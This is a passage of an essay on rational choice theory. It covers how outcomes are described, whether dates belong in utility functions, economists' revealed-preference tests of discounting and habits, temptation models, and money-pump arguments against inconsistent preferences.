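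Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, because consistency depends on what the person is trying to do. Anna's two choices conflict if she wants the healthiest snack, but not if she wants whatever appeals to her at the moment. Discussing economists who equate rationality with consistency, Sugden (1991) similarly argues that choices are consistent with one another only relative to some theory.

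This makes it harder to treat the axioms as purely formal requirements, but we can still use them to criticise someone's choices if we know something about what he cares about. If we know that Maurice minds only boredom, fear and cowardice, we can criticise him for choosing the seaside over Rome, Rome over home, and home over the seaside, since cowardice doesn't come into any of those choices.

### Who chooses the description?

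Mamou thinks Broome blames decision theory for not doing something it isn't meant to do. He argues that decision theorists assume their description of a choice includes everything relevant that the person cares about. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, the outcomes are sums of money. If the person also likes the look of red balls, the description is wrong, and any inconsistency we find in her choices may be due to that. Leonard Savage, who gave one of the standard versions of expected utility theory, also required a description to include everything relevant.

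So Maurice can't switch between descriptions to suit himself. He is irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything he cares about, but he may be rational if he also cares about cowardice. Decision theory takes the description as given, and Mamou wants a separate theory to determine which descriptions are acceptable. He rejects step 6 because a Humean view about combinations of preferences doesn't settle whether there are restrictions on how we describe them.

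His division of labour matters in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the choice was between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, most chose the gamble. These choices conflict only if "200 people saved" and "400 people dead" are the same outcome. Most of us would say they are, but that judgement depends on what we think matters about the disease, which the axioms don't specify.

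Filipović replies that Mamou has only moved the problem. Herb cares whether the alternative to Fiat is Volkswagen or Renault, so a description of everything that matters to him includes the alternative, and his cycle disappears. Filipović thinks this will happen with almost anyone. A person who ranks an option high on one menu and low on another usually has a reason, and if the description includes that reason, the option counts as two outcomes.

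That seems right about people who have a reason and stand by it, but not everyone does. Anna might look at her form for the caterer, notice the cycle, and cross out one answer as a mistake. The menu would then have been irrelevant to her, and Mamou's rule would let us call her original answers inconsistent. His rule therefore still excludes some patterns, though fewer than Broome's.

Another option is to use a theory that depends less on how outcomes are described. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory can assign a value to "staying at home" without specifying whether it would be cowardly. It averages the values of the two ways staying at home could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. If Maurice thinks both are equally likely, staying at home is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. But when he gets an invitation, he learns whether staying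 at home would be cowardly. It is worth 4 if the invitation is to Rome, so he stays, and 1 if it is to the mountains, so he goes. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't help settle whether Maurice is rational, because we still have to decide whether he is allowed to care about cowardice.

Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some areas of life. Maurice could then have cyclic preferences and still be rational, but Herb, who is trying to make money, could not. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also accepts some cycles as rational, and denies that this leads to scepticism about rational choice. Both give up the claim that every rational person has a utility function, at least in those areas. Splitting outcomes is still more useful for representing behaviour with numbers, provided that the split applies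 to more than the choice that prompted it. If Maurice dislikes acting like a coward, for example, we can also infer something about how he would react to an invitation to go skydiving.

### Which dates count

Whether a date belongs in the description of an outcome depends on the rule for telling outcomes apart. If there is no limit on what counts as a difference, the date always belongs. Under Broome's rule, it belongs only if it makes a difference that it is rational to care about. Under Dreier's and Mamou's rules, it belongs if the person in fact cares about it.

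Hunger is the easiest case. Suppose Anna is hungry at noon and has eaten by two o'clock. A sandwich at noon is better for her than the same sandwich at two, and she cares about the difference, so all the rules allow us to count them as different outcomes. The time matters only because of her hunger. If lunch were late one day, the sandwich at two would be better.

A person's hunger when she orders a snack for next week doesn't make next week's crisps any better, so by Broome's rule it is not part of the outcome. Dreier's and Mamou's rules would include it only if she cared how hungry she had been when she ordered, and most people don't.

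In Strotz's example of champagne on 26 September, the date is a birthday. Broome counts champagne on the birthday as a different outcome from champagne on another day if the occasion makes it more enjoyable, and Dreier and Mamou do so if the drinker cares about the occasion. The calendar date itself makes no difference on either view, because if the family moves the party to Saturday, the extra value moves with it.

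Derek Parfit imagined a man for whom the day of the week matters in itself. The man cares about pain and pleasure in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and no further reason for this indifference. When Tuesday arrives, he cares what is happening to him as much as anyone would.

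Suppose that a man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but that otherwise agony is worth −100 to him and a mild pain −1. On Monday he can schedule agony for Tuesday or a mild pain for Wednesday. He schedules the agony, because it counts as 0 and the mild pain as −1. If he can still change the appointment on Tuesday morning, he will, because he now cares about that day's pain. A function of dated outcomes can't fit both choices. A function of the pain and the delay fails too, because on Wednesday he would choose a mild pain on Friday over agony on Thursday, although the delays are the same as on Monday. To fit all his choices, the function must include the pain, the delay and the day of the week on which the pain falls.

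*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Sharon Street's observation that if the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays changes his preferences at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in effect at war. A second man, who didn't care about Tuesdays even on Tuesdays, would have no such conflict. He would go through with a Tuesday operation however much it hurt, and wouldn't pay a cent to move it to another day. A utility function over dated outcomes would fit him if it assigned 0 to anything that happens on a Tuesday. His preference is just as strange as the first man's, so if anything is wrong with the first man's preference, it can't be the conflict between his earlier and later selves.

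*Examples of irrational desires* (2007) calls the preference irrational because it is arbitrary and treats like cases differently. Being on a Tuesday doesn't seem to make agony less bad, so Broome's rule would presumably leave the day out and require the man to treat Tuesday's pain like any other. Dreier's and Mamou's rules include the day because he cares about it. A Humean who tries to exclude the day by requiring people to treat like cases alike has to say which cases are alike, and that brings back step 5 of Broome's dilemma.

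Anyone who does say so may have little to appeal to except intuition. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) complains that Parfit gives rational importance to pain but presumably not to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for the difference. The judgement may still be right. But a critic who uses it to deny that the man has a utility function is criticising what he cares about, since his choices are consistent once we know what that is.

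| Feature of the choice | Broome's rule | Dreier's and Mamou's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger when eating | Counts | Counts |
| Hunger when ordering for another day | Does not count | Counts only if the person cares about it |
| A birthday | Counts if the occasion makes the outcome better | Counts if the person cares about it |
| Being on a future Tuesday | Does not count | Counts for Parfit's man |
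| The day of choosing, in itself | Does not count | Counts only if the person cares about it |

The last row applies to Anna, because her utility function relied on the day of choosing. Choosing the apple a week earlier doesn't make it any better or worse, and she would probably say that she doesn't care when she chose it. If so, none of these rules lets us distinguish the two apples. Transitivity applies to preferences held at the same time, so this doesn't make her irrational, and she may have changed her mind. But we then have to describe her as ranking the same snacks differently on two days. Broome rejects a related way of splitting outcomes for a similar reason. He argues that if a comparison only brings different considerations to mind, it doesn't change how good the outcome is. Anna may have thought of her health when she ordered and of the taste when she saw the tray, but this didn't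 change the apple.

Anna's earlier order could make the outcomes different even if the date doesn't. If she feels, as many of the employees in Amsterdam did, that she should take what she ordered, taking the chocolate means going back on a decision. Under all the rules, "chocolate after ordering an apple" could then be a separate outcome, and a utility function could fit her choices by giving it a higher number than the apple. But feeling that she should take the apple makes the chocolate less attractive on 8 October, so that feeling can't explain why she took the chocolate.

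## How economists test utility functions over dated goods

Economists rarely ask whether a date belongs in the description of an outcome, because their standard theory of markets has included one since the 1950s. In *Theory of Value* (1959), Gérard Debreu defined a good by its physical characteristics and its date and place of delivery. Following Kenneth Arrow, he also let the definition include the circumstances of delivery, so an umbrella delivered in Amsterdam on 8 October if it rains is a different good from the same umbrella delivered if it stays dry. Theorists can therefore apply the mathematics of choosing between apples and oranges to time and risk just by reinterpreting the word "good", as Echenique explains in *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019).

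In Debreu's theory, the date attached to a good is the date of the outcome. The date of choice never varies, because everyone trades at the beginning, before anyone learns how uncertain events will turn out (University of Pittsburgh lecture notes, *Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium*, 2018). Anna would order all her snacks for life on one morning and make no later choices.

### One lifetime, one choice

When goods are dated, a lifetime of consumption is a single choice from one menu, and a single choice can't be inconsistent with itself. Suppose Grace buys coffee and bread in January and February. Each February price is discounted to the amount she would have to set aside in January, at the going interest rate, to pay it.

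| | Coffee | Bread | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 bags at $2 | 6 loaves at $1 | $14 |
| February | 6 bags at $3 | 8 loaves at $1 | $26 |

We can fit a utility function to these purchases by multiplying the logarithm of each quantity by the amount she spent on it:

8 × log(January coffee) + 6 × log(January bread) + 18 × log(February coffee) + 8 × log(February bread).

Someone who maximises a sum like this divides her money in proportion to the multipliers, so with $40 to spend, Grace would spend on each good exactly what she actually spent. The same formula works for any number of months and goods, whatever the prices. It is also additively separable, so any record of one life is consistent with even that assumption, as long as tastes may differ from date to date.

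Requiring people to stick to their plans doesn't make the utility function testable from purchases either. Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, considers people for whom the value of life from today onwards depends only on today's consumption and the value of life from tomorrow onwards, always combined by the same rule. Such people never want to revise a plan. Kubler proves that, without uncertainty, some function of this kind fits any series of purchases and savings. It would fit everything that present-biased Ben buys, so his purchases alone can't prove that he is inconsistent over time. In the proof, the value of the future is different at every date, so it can serve as a date label.

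Kubler recovers some testable predictions by assuming that Grace's ranking of this month's baskets doesn't depend on how good her future will be. Her purchases within each month must then fit one ranking of baskets. If there is only one good, baskets differ only in quantity, and the assumption alone may again rule out no behaviour.

### What each restriction forbids

Additive separability starts to matter when the same person chooses from several lifetime budgets, as people can in a laboratory. It forbids the trade-off between two dates from depending on what happens at a third. If Grace would give up two bags of coffee in January for three in February, she must accept the same exchange whether she has plenty of coffee in March or none. (Eva, who repeats yesterday's path round the lake, breaks this restriction.)

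Economists usually go further and assume exponential discounting. They use the same utility function for every month's basket and multiply the result by Strotz's constant factor *k* once for each month of delay. This rules out both Grace liking coffee more in February than in January and present bias like Ben's.

Habit models loosen the assumption slightly further. Grace's utility in March may now depend on how much coffee she drank in February, but not in January. If her consumption is the same in two months, and she drank the same amount of coffee in the month before each, then both months must give her equal enjoyment before discounting. Each further month of memory removes some of these comparisons. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford 2010) derives a test for these models and notes that nothing is left to test once the memory is as long as the record.

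### Swapping two baskets

To check whether Grace's purchases fit exponential discounting, we first set *k* = 1, so that she weights both months equally. If she had eaten the February basket in January and the January basket in February, her total utility would have been the same. At January prices the February basket costs 6 × $2 + 8 × $1 = $20. At February prices the January basket costs 4 × $3 + 6 × $1 = $18. The swap would have cost $38, but she spent $40. She could have had the same utility and $2 left over for more bread, so she didn't maximise any utility function of this form with *k* = 1.

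To allow for impatience, write *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ for the discounted prices in the two months and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the baskets, with *ρ*₁·*c*₂ meaning the cost of the second basket at the first month's prices. The general condition for two months is

*ρ*₁·*c*₁ − *ρ*₁·*c*₂ ≤ (*ρ*₂·*c*₁ − *ρ*₂·*c*₂) / *k*.

This follows from an inequality in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (Gauthier, 2024). The left side is a lower limit on how much more utility the first basket gives Grace than the second. If the difference were any smaller, she would have bought the second basket in January. The right side is an upper limit, because if the difference were any larger, she would have bought the first basket in February. For Grace, the inequality is 14 − 20 ≤ (18 − 26)/*k*, or −6 ≤ −8/*k*, which requires *k* to be at least 4/3, so she would have to care at least a third more about February than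 about January. Economists who test the model normally allow only values up to 1, so Grace fails the test.

If she had made the same purchases in the opposite order, with the expensive coffee and the bigger basket in January, the condition would have been 8 ≤ 6/*k*, which any *k* up to 3/4 satisfies. Impatience can explain why someone buys more at a higher price only if the higher price comes first.

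A longer record also requires checking rings of three or more months, in which each month's basket moves to the next place in the ring. Browning's *A Nonparametric Test of the Life-Cycle Rational Expectations Hypothesis* (1989) introduced a test of this kind. If every ring passes for some *k*, a single monthly utility function fits all the purchases, and economists don't have to guess its formula. The test assumes that people foresee prices and incomes and can borrow and save freely at the interest rate used for discounting, so a failure may mean that one of these assumptions is false rather than reflect the person's tastes.

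Grace would pass if we ignored saving and asked only whether one ranking of baskets fits each month's shopping. In February she could have afforded the January basket and chose a different one, but in January the February basket cost more than her $14. Economists call the condition for such a ranking the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A buyer breaks it if her purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of choices, that she prefers one basket to another, yet she bought the second when the first would have cost less.

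### Nations and households

Browning applied his condition to post-war consumption in the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, treating each country as one consumer. Each country's data violated the condition when tested over the whole period, though long stretches satisfied it.

A simpler check of the American figures compares changes in consumption with the interest rate after tax and inflation. A patient consumer's consumption should rise when this rate is positive, because waiting makes goods cheaper, and fall when it is negative. In *Life-Cycle Models of Consumption*, Deaton (1986) found that American consumption between 1954 and 1984 rose every year except 1974, although the rate was negative in more than half of those years. Only 15 of the 31 years fit the prediction. Adding impatience does little to explain the increases, since impatience gives people a reason to consume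 less later.

Deaton blamed the practice of treating a nation as a single consumer more than he blamed the theory. Suppose everyone's consumption rises steadily with age, as the model predicts when interest rates are high enough. As old people with high consumption die, young people with low consumption replace them. If the population isn't growing or getting richer, total consumption stays flat even though every individual behaves as the theory predicts. A test of the theory therefore has to follow individuals, or at least households.

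Crawford did this with a Spanish survey that followed households for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. He separately tested 2,388 households that bought tobacco, so their tastes could differ without limit. Their spending covered 14 groups of goods. To find out how demanding each test was, he calculated how often it would reject random purchases. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed judging a theory by how much more often real people pass its test than random choices do. The last two columns of the table follow from Crawford's figures.

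| Model | Households that pass | Random choices that pass | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of baskets, saving ignored | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Exponential discounting | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit, one quarter of memory | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit, two quarters of memory | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| Habits in all goods, one quarter of memory | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

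The 97 per cent pass rate in the first row is weak evidence for utility theory, because almost any purchases would have passed. Prices changed so little from quarter to quarter that households seldom had a chance to contradict themselves. Exponential discounting is a demanding test, and very few households pass it. With one quarter of memory for tobacco, the pass rate rises to about 25 per cent, which is no better than chance. The model with two quarters of memory does best by Selten's measure, although four out of five random shoppers would also pass. When Crawford combined two quarters of memory for tobacco with one for everything else, all but three households passed, but this test was very easy to pass.

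Allowing for errors in the data, like adding memory, can make a household's spending fit the model. The survey recorded what people spent, but Crawford had to take prices and interest rates from national statistics. Of the households that failed the one-quarter habit model, half would have passed if their own interest rate had differed from the national one by about half a percentage point. In a simulation by Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, errors in the data led Browning's test to wrongly reject exponential discounting in 79.4 per cent of cases. Using their own test, which allows for measurement error, they found support for exponential discounting among Spanish people who live alone.

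That result suggests a different explanation for some of the failures Crawford found, since all his households were couples. Clara and Dan showed how two consistent people can make inconsistent decisions together. Adams, Cherchye, De Rock and Verriest (2014), in *Consume Now or Later?*, tested this idea on the Spanish data. Their model gives each partner stable tastes and their own discount rate, and lets the couple renegotiate how much say each has. It could explain purchases that looked inconsistent when they treated the couple as one person. The tastes themselves may also depend on whether someone has a partner. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether preferences are stable between singles and couples in three household panels, including a Dutch and a Spanish one, and finds evidence against stability in all three.

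Gauthier measures how close a household comes to exponential discounting, rather than just passing or failing it. He divides the cost of every basket the household didn't buy by a number *e* between 0 and 1, which raises that cost, and the household's score is the largest *e* at which it passes. Grace's purchases cost $40 and the swap $38, so with *k* = 1 her score is 38/40 = 0.95, and no smaller *k* improves it. Gauthier used two years of checkout records from 494 American households, covering 375 products. The average score was 0.80 and the best 0.956, so no household passed exactly. The same households averaged 0.96 when he required only that their purchases fit a single ranking of baskets, so most of their departures from the model are in how they spread spending over time.

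The discount factors that fit these households best are hard to believe. They average 0.877 per four-week period, which makes a pleasure a year away worth less than a fifth of the same pleasure today. People may buy coffee when it is on offer and drink it later. In a model that treats purchases as consumption, that would look like a change in appetite.

### Present bias in the laboratory and the shop

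In an experiment, the same person can divide money between dates many times at different interest rates, and the pattern of those choices can violate additive separability. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2020), in *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, worked out the conditions that choices must meet to be consistent with several models, and applied them to two such experiments. In one of them, each participant made 45 choices.

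Few participants fit exponential discounting. Adding Ben's present bias accounted for no more participants in one experiment and very few more in the other. About half fit a sum of dated utilities in which every date has its own function. Changes in taste from one date to another can't explain why the rest didn't fit, because the model already allows any such change. Echenique and colleagues take these failures as a sign that models without separability may matter.

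In *Non-parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) found more support for present bias in household purchases. They derived conditions that present-biased people's purchases should satisfy, and found that this model explained a panel of households significantly better than the alternatives they considered. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experimental finding, because the experimental participants divided money and committed themselves on the spot, whereas the households bought things to use and could change their plans every time they went shopping.

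Blow and colleagues have not refuted Kubler, because they compared only particular models with the same tastes at every date. A household whose choices fit present bias but not exponential discounting would still fit one of Kubler's time-consistent functions, if the value of its future is allowed to affect what it wants today.

### Fixed tastes and accumulated experience

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, so that the utility function stays fixed while the state varies. On their account, someone listens to more and more music because past listening has built up a stock of experience that lets her get more appreciation out of each hour, not because her tastes have changed. With heroin, the stock built up by past use reduces the euphoria from each dose.

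Becker and Stigler objected to explaining behaviour by changes in taste because an economist can invent one to explain anything. Critics have made the same charge against their alternative, because nobody observes a stock of musical experience. If the theorist may choose how large the stock is each month and what it does, the fixed utility function behaves exactly like one with a separate taste for every date. The theorist could then explain Grace's extra coffee in February by assuming that her stock of coffee experience had grown by whatever amount fits her choice.

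The charge fails if the theorist ties the stock to something measurable and uses the same rule every month. Demuynck and Verriest (2013) derived conditions like Browning's for a model in which all past consumption acts through one stock of addiction. Under such models, a permanent price rise should reduce smoking more in the long run than at first, as the stock runs down. A price rise that smokers expect next year should reduce smoking today, because keeping up the habit has become less attractive. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, found both effects in American data, with a long-run response almost twice the short-run one.

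Passing this kind of test may still mean little. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same statistical method to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared addictive. The method can make any consumption that changes slowly look like a habit. But habit models do sometimes fail. In *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, Dynan (2000) found no evidence of habits in the yearly food spending of American households.

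A habit model that fits the data may still have the wrong variable in the state. People can also enjoy looking forward to what they will consume, so today's utility can depend on future consumption. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, prove that any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits a habit model in their general class also fits a model of anticipation, and vice versa. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to assume more about the utility function or collect a different kind of evidence.

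### Can anyone refute maximisation?

In *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981), Lawrence Boland argued that criticising the hypothesis is a waste of time. He read it as the claim that each person maximises something. Finding people who do doesn't prove it, because the claim is about everyone. If someone turns out not to maximise a particular function, that doesn't refute it either, because she may be maximising something else. Boland denied that this makes the claim a tautology, since it could be false even though nobody could show that it was.

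Philippe Mongin disputed this in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986), with utility theory as his example. A theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 makes it possible to refute the claim "there is some utility function" without trying every function. As Echenique states the theorem, some utility function fits a finite set of purchases exactly when they satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, provided the buyer can always find something slightly better than what she has.

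Two purchases are enough to violate the axiom. Suppose one basket costs $10 and another $8, and Grace buys the first. A week later the prices are swapped and she buys the second. Each week she turns down the cheaper basket, even though she buys that same basket in the other week, when it costs more. No utility function over the two baskets fits these choices, whatever its form.

Boland could answer that Grace maximises a function of more than the baskets, such as the baskets and the week. He would be right, which is why his argument works against critics of the unrestricted claim. But it doesn't protect an economist who has specified in advance which goods count and whether their dates matter. Crawford's table contains several claims that specify this, and most of his households made choices that violated one of them.

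### Paying for a shorter menu

Adding detail to the description of an outcome usually makes a utility function harder to refute. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found an exception in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), where they study preferences between menus from which the person will choose later. A menu that is itself an option can appear in many choices, which gives economists more to test, whereas a snack labelled with its menu can appear only in choices from that menu.

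If Anna expects simply to take the snack she likes best, a menu is worth as much to her as the best snack on it, so removing an option can't make her better off. Suppose she would nevertheless pay the caterer ten cents to bring only the apple rather than the apple and the chocolate. A standard utility function over snacks can't explain this, but she might pay to avoid being tempted by the chocolate.

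Gul and Pesendorfer give each snack two numbers, *u* for how good she thinks it is and *v* for how much it tempts her. The value of a menu is

the highest *u* + *v* on the menu, minus the highest *v* on the menu.

Let the apple have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and the chocolate *u* = 2 and *v* = 2. On its own, the apple is worth 5 and the chocolate 4 − 2 = 2. The menu with both is worth 5 − 2 = 3, because she takes the apple but loses 2 by resisting the chocolate. If the chocolate had *v* = 4, she would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as chocolate alone. In either case she would pay for the menu with only the apple. She has one set of preferences between menus, at one date, so we don't have to describe her as two people with different plans.

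These numbers must satisfy a restriction called set betweenness. If Anna ranks menu *A* at least as high as menu *B*, she must rank the combined menu no higher than *A* and no lower than *B*. To see why, suppose the snack with the highest *u* + *v* and the most tempting snack come from the same menu. The combined menu is then worth exactly as much as that menu. If they come from different menus, the combined menu has the higher *u* + *v* of one and the stronger temptation of the other, so its value lies between theirs.

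Anna violates the axiom if she prefers a menu with both the apple and the chocolate to a menu with only one of them. She might reasonably want both if she doesn't know how hungry she will be. She also violates it if she prefers each of the menus "apple and chocolate" and "apple and crisps" to a menu of all three. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) defends choices like this, because someone who isn't sure which snack will tempt her runs a greater risk when both are on the menu. So some sensible people violate the axiom, and an experimenter can find them by asking which menu they want.

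Séverine Toussaert tested the theory in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018) by tempting people to read a story during a tedious task. Between a quarter and a third of the participants ranked the menus as people with costly self-control should. They liked not having the story available best, then having the choice, then having to read it. When given the choice, almost all of them resisted, as they had expected to. Ben's present bias doesn't explain these people, because he would pay to remove an option only if he expected to take it.

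Options can also matter after the person has turned them down. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, describe someone who pays $100 for a ticket to a distant basketball game and then drives there through a snowstorm, because staying at home would mean admitting that he shouldn't have bought it. If he had instead got the ticket free and lost $100 through an unexpectedly high heating bill, he would have the same ticket, money and weather but no purchase to justify, so Eyster and colleagues predict that he would stay at home. If utility depends on what he does and on the state of the world, but not on the options he once had, he should do the same in both cases.

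## Whether losing money through changing preferences shows inconsistency

People can lose money by choosing differently at different times. In the extreme case, called a *money pump*, a person accepts a series of trades that leaves her with what she had at the start but less money. Many philosophers and economists take this as proof that her preferences are inconsistent. But some people who pay to swap and then pay to swap back have spent their money well.

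Isabel has a drinks machine on her desk that makes either tea or coffee, and the supplier charges ten cents to switch it. She likes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, so she pays twice a day. The machine was set to tea when she arrived on Monday. On Friday evening it is set to tea again, and she is a dollar poorer. Suppose the drink she prefers at a given time of day is worth a dollar to her and the other is worth nothing. Leaving the machine on tea would have given her five dollars' worth of enjoyment over the week. Switching gave her ten dollars' worth, and she paid one dollar for it.

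Ben values anything due after today at 0.7 times what it would be worth to him today. He holds 10 units due on day 10, and on day 0 he pays 0.1 of a unit to exchange them for 12 units due on day 11. On day 10 he could have the 10 units at once, so he pays another 0.1 to change back.

| What Ben does | What he gets | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | 10 units on day 10 | 7 | 10 |
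| Makes only the first swap | 12 units on day 11, less 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Makes both swaps | 10 units on day 10, less 0.2 | 6.83 | 9.9 |

The last column leaves out the fee from day 0, which Ben can't get back. After both swaps, he has his original 10 units on the original day, but has paid 0.2. Any function of dated consumption and money that treats more as better ranks this outcome below refusing the first swap. Ben also ranks it lower on both days, at 6.83 against 7 and 9.9 against 10. A trader who knew him well could have charged nearly 1.4 for the first swap and nearly 1.6 for the second, taking almost 3 of his 10 units.

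A utility function can still rank the bottom row first. For example, one that gives Ben a point for every swap scores the three rows 0, 1 and 2. A function that includes the date of choice also fits both swaps.

Isabel got something for her money between payments. Ben held only a claim to 12 units from day 0 to day 10, and he gave it up before it paid out.

### What the argument assumes

The standard money pump doesn't require time to pass. Anna has an apple and, as on her form for the caterer, prefers an apple to crisps, crisps to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. The caterer offers to swap her apple for chocolate, then the chocolate for crisps, and then the crisps for an apple, charging ten cents each time. She accepts every trade and ends up with an apple and thirty cents less. The caterer can start again at once, whereas Ben's trader has to wait for the next pair of dated payments.

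To conclude that Anna is irrational, we need at least six premises.

1. She has all three preferences at the same time.
2. She will pay a small sum to exchange a snack for one she prefers.
3. She judges each offer on its own, whatever she has already swapped and whatever offers are still to come.
4. The apple she gets back is worth the same to her as the one she gave up.
5. An apple and all her money is better for her than an apple and thirty cents less.
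6. It is irrational to have preferences that lead her into a sure loss she could have avoided by not trading.

People rarely state all of these assumptions. A comment under *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on LessWrong, points out two of them. Each option must have a slightly worse version that the person would still trade for, and her past trades must not affect what she wants next. The commenter thinks such assumptions may well be realistic, but they are about what the person cares about and don't follow from the axioms.

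Ben doesn't satisfy the first premise, because he never ranks the 10 units both above and below the 12 at the same moment. His loss shows he is inconsistent only if we also assume that a person's preferences should agree from one date to the next, and that assumption is what's in dispute.

Losing money through changing preferences doesn't by itself show inconsistency. Someone might buy a football season ticket in May, lose interest over the summer, and pay a fee to return the ticket in August. Like Ben, she ends up where she started but with less money. If she couldn't have known in May that her interest would fade, she made no mistake on either date. Ben's case is different because his change of mind is regular and he could have seen it coming. But then his loss shows that he planned badly, which people with stable preferences also do.

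Even Anna has an answer to the fifth premise. She can agree that she would rather have the thirty cents back, but point out that she spent them on three swaps, each of which she thought an improvement. She can then ask why she should revise her preferences because she lost the money, instead of concluding that the swaps were worth it. In a footnote to her essay for AI Impacts, Grace thinks it unclear whether a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own lights, want to reform. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also dissatisfied with the idea that the reason to make one's values coherent is to avoid money pumps.

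Some defenders reply that the possibility of exploiting Anna is a sign of a deeper inconsistency, whether or not anyone ever does it. That seems right about Anna, because she can't follow all her rankings when all three snacks are on the tray. But then losing money would only illustrate a cycle that was already in the rankings on her form. Ben's rankings contain no cycle on any one day, so losing money would illustrate only that his preferences had changed.

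### Seeing the next offer coming

The easiest premise to deny is that people judge each offer on its own. If Ben knows on day 0 that he will swap back on day 10, he knows that the first swap won't get him the 12 units. He is choosing between refusing, worth 7, and making both swaps, worth 6.83, so he refuses and loses nothing. Planning around his later choice in this way is one of Strotz's two strategies. The other is to bind himself, and on day 0 he would pay up to 1.3 for a lock that made the first swap irreversible.

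A trader can exploit this foresight. Suppose Ben holds the 12 units due on day 11. The trader says he will offer Ben 10 units on day 10, paid immediately, in exchange for the 12, but will promise not to make the offer if Ben pays him 1 unit today. Ben knows that he would accept the offer, so his position is worth 7 to him without the promise. With the promise it is worth 8.4 − 1 = 7.4, so he buys it. He would not have done so if he hadn't foreseen that he would give in. He has paid 1 unit to keep the 12 he already had, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing the offer on day 10.

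Foresight doesn't protect Anna either. Suppose the caterer tells her his whole plan in advance. If she pays him five cents now, she keeps her apple and he goes away. If she doesn't, he will offer to swap it for crisps for free, and if she refuses, he will offer to swap it for chocolate for free. She works backwards. She would accept the chocolate, because she prefers it to an apple. Refusing the crisps would therefore get her chocolate, and since she prefers crisps to chocolate, she would accept the crisps. Not paying would therefore leave her with crisps, and she would give ten cents to have an apple instead. So she pays five cents to keep an apple she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

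The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defended money-pump arguments at length in 2022, uses a series of this kind to answer the objection from foresight. He holds that there are compelling money pumps against anyone who violates completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one.

Both traders would fail against someone who can stick to a plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*. A resolute Anna decides to keep her apple and turns down the crisps and the chocolate because that was the plan. A resolute Ben decides to hold on to his 12 units and does so on day 10, although by then he values the 10 units more.

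Critics of resolute choice, including Gustafsson, ask why Ben should act on day 10 on preferences he no longer has. They argue that only the options still open to him can matter by then, and of those he prefers the 10 units. One answer is that on day 10 he cares about keeping to his plan. His utility function must then include what he planned, so "12 units, as planned" is a different outcome from "12 units". The other answer is that he keeps to the plan against his preferences. Then his valuations still change between the two days, but his choices don't, and a function of dated outcomes fits everything he does. Whether he has that function depends on whether "preferences" means what he chooses or what he would rather have.

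In practice, a trader who sold people ways to bind themselves might make little money, since hardly anyone in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues would pay for one. Some participants may have been relying on willpower, and others may not have expected to change their minds.

Critics also object that even a person with a single, stable utility function can be led to a sure loss by an infinite series of offers. Imagine that the caterer cuts an apple into infinitely many slices, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to someone one at a time, faster and faster. If she takes infinitely many, he fines her a hundred dollars. Whatever she does about the other slices, taking this one gets her a little more apple and doesn't affect the fine, because one slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes every slice and pays the fine, though she would rather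 have stopped early. The objection does little to defend Anna, because she loses money in three trades and nobody will ever face infinitely many offers. But it does show that a sure loss isn't by definition a sign of inconsistent preferences.

### Remembering the last offer

People can also avoid losses by taking their past choices into account. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used this to attack the claim that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to end up with less than she could have had for certain. He denied that any theorem proves this claim, and his main counterexample was a person with incomplete preferences.

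Suppose a donor can't say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, and adding $100 to either option wouldn't decide it for her. She has paid for a scheme that will teach two people to read, and has $100 left over. Someone offers her a scheme that will get two people to sixty in exchange for her scheme and the $100. She has no objection, so she accepts. He then offers to exchange that for a scheme that will teach two people to read, with no money back, and she accepts again. She has lost $100, though neither exchange went against her judgement.

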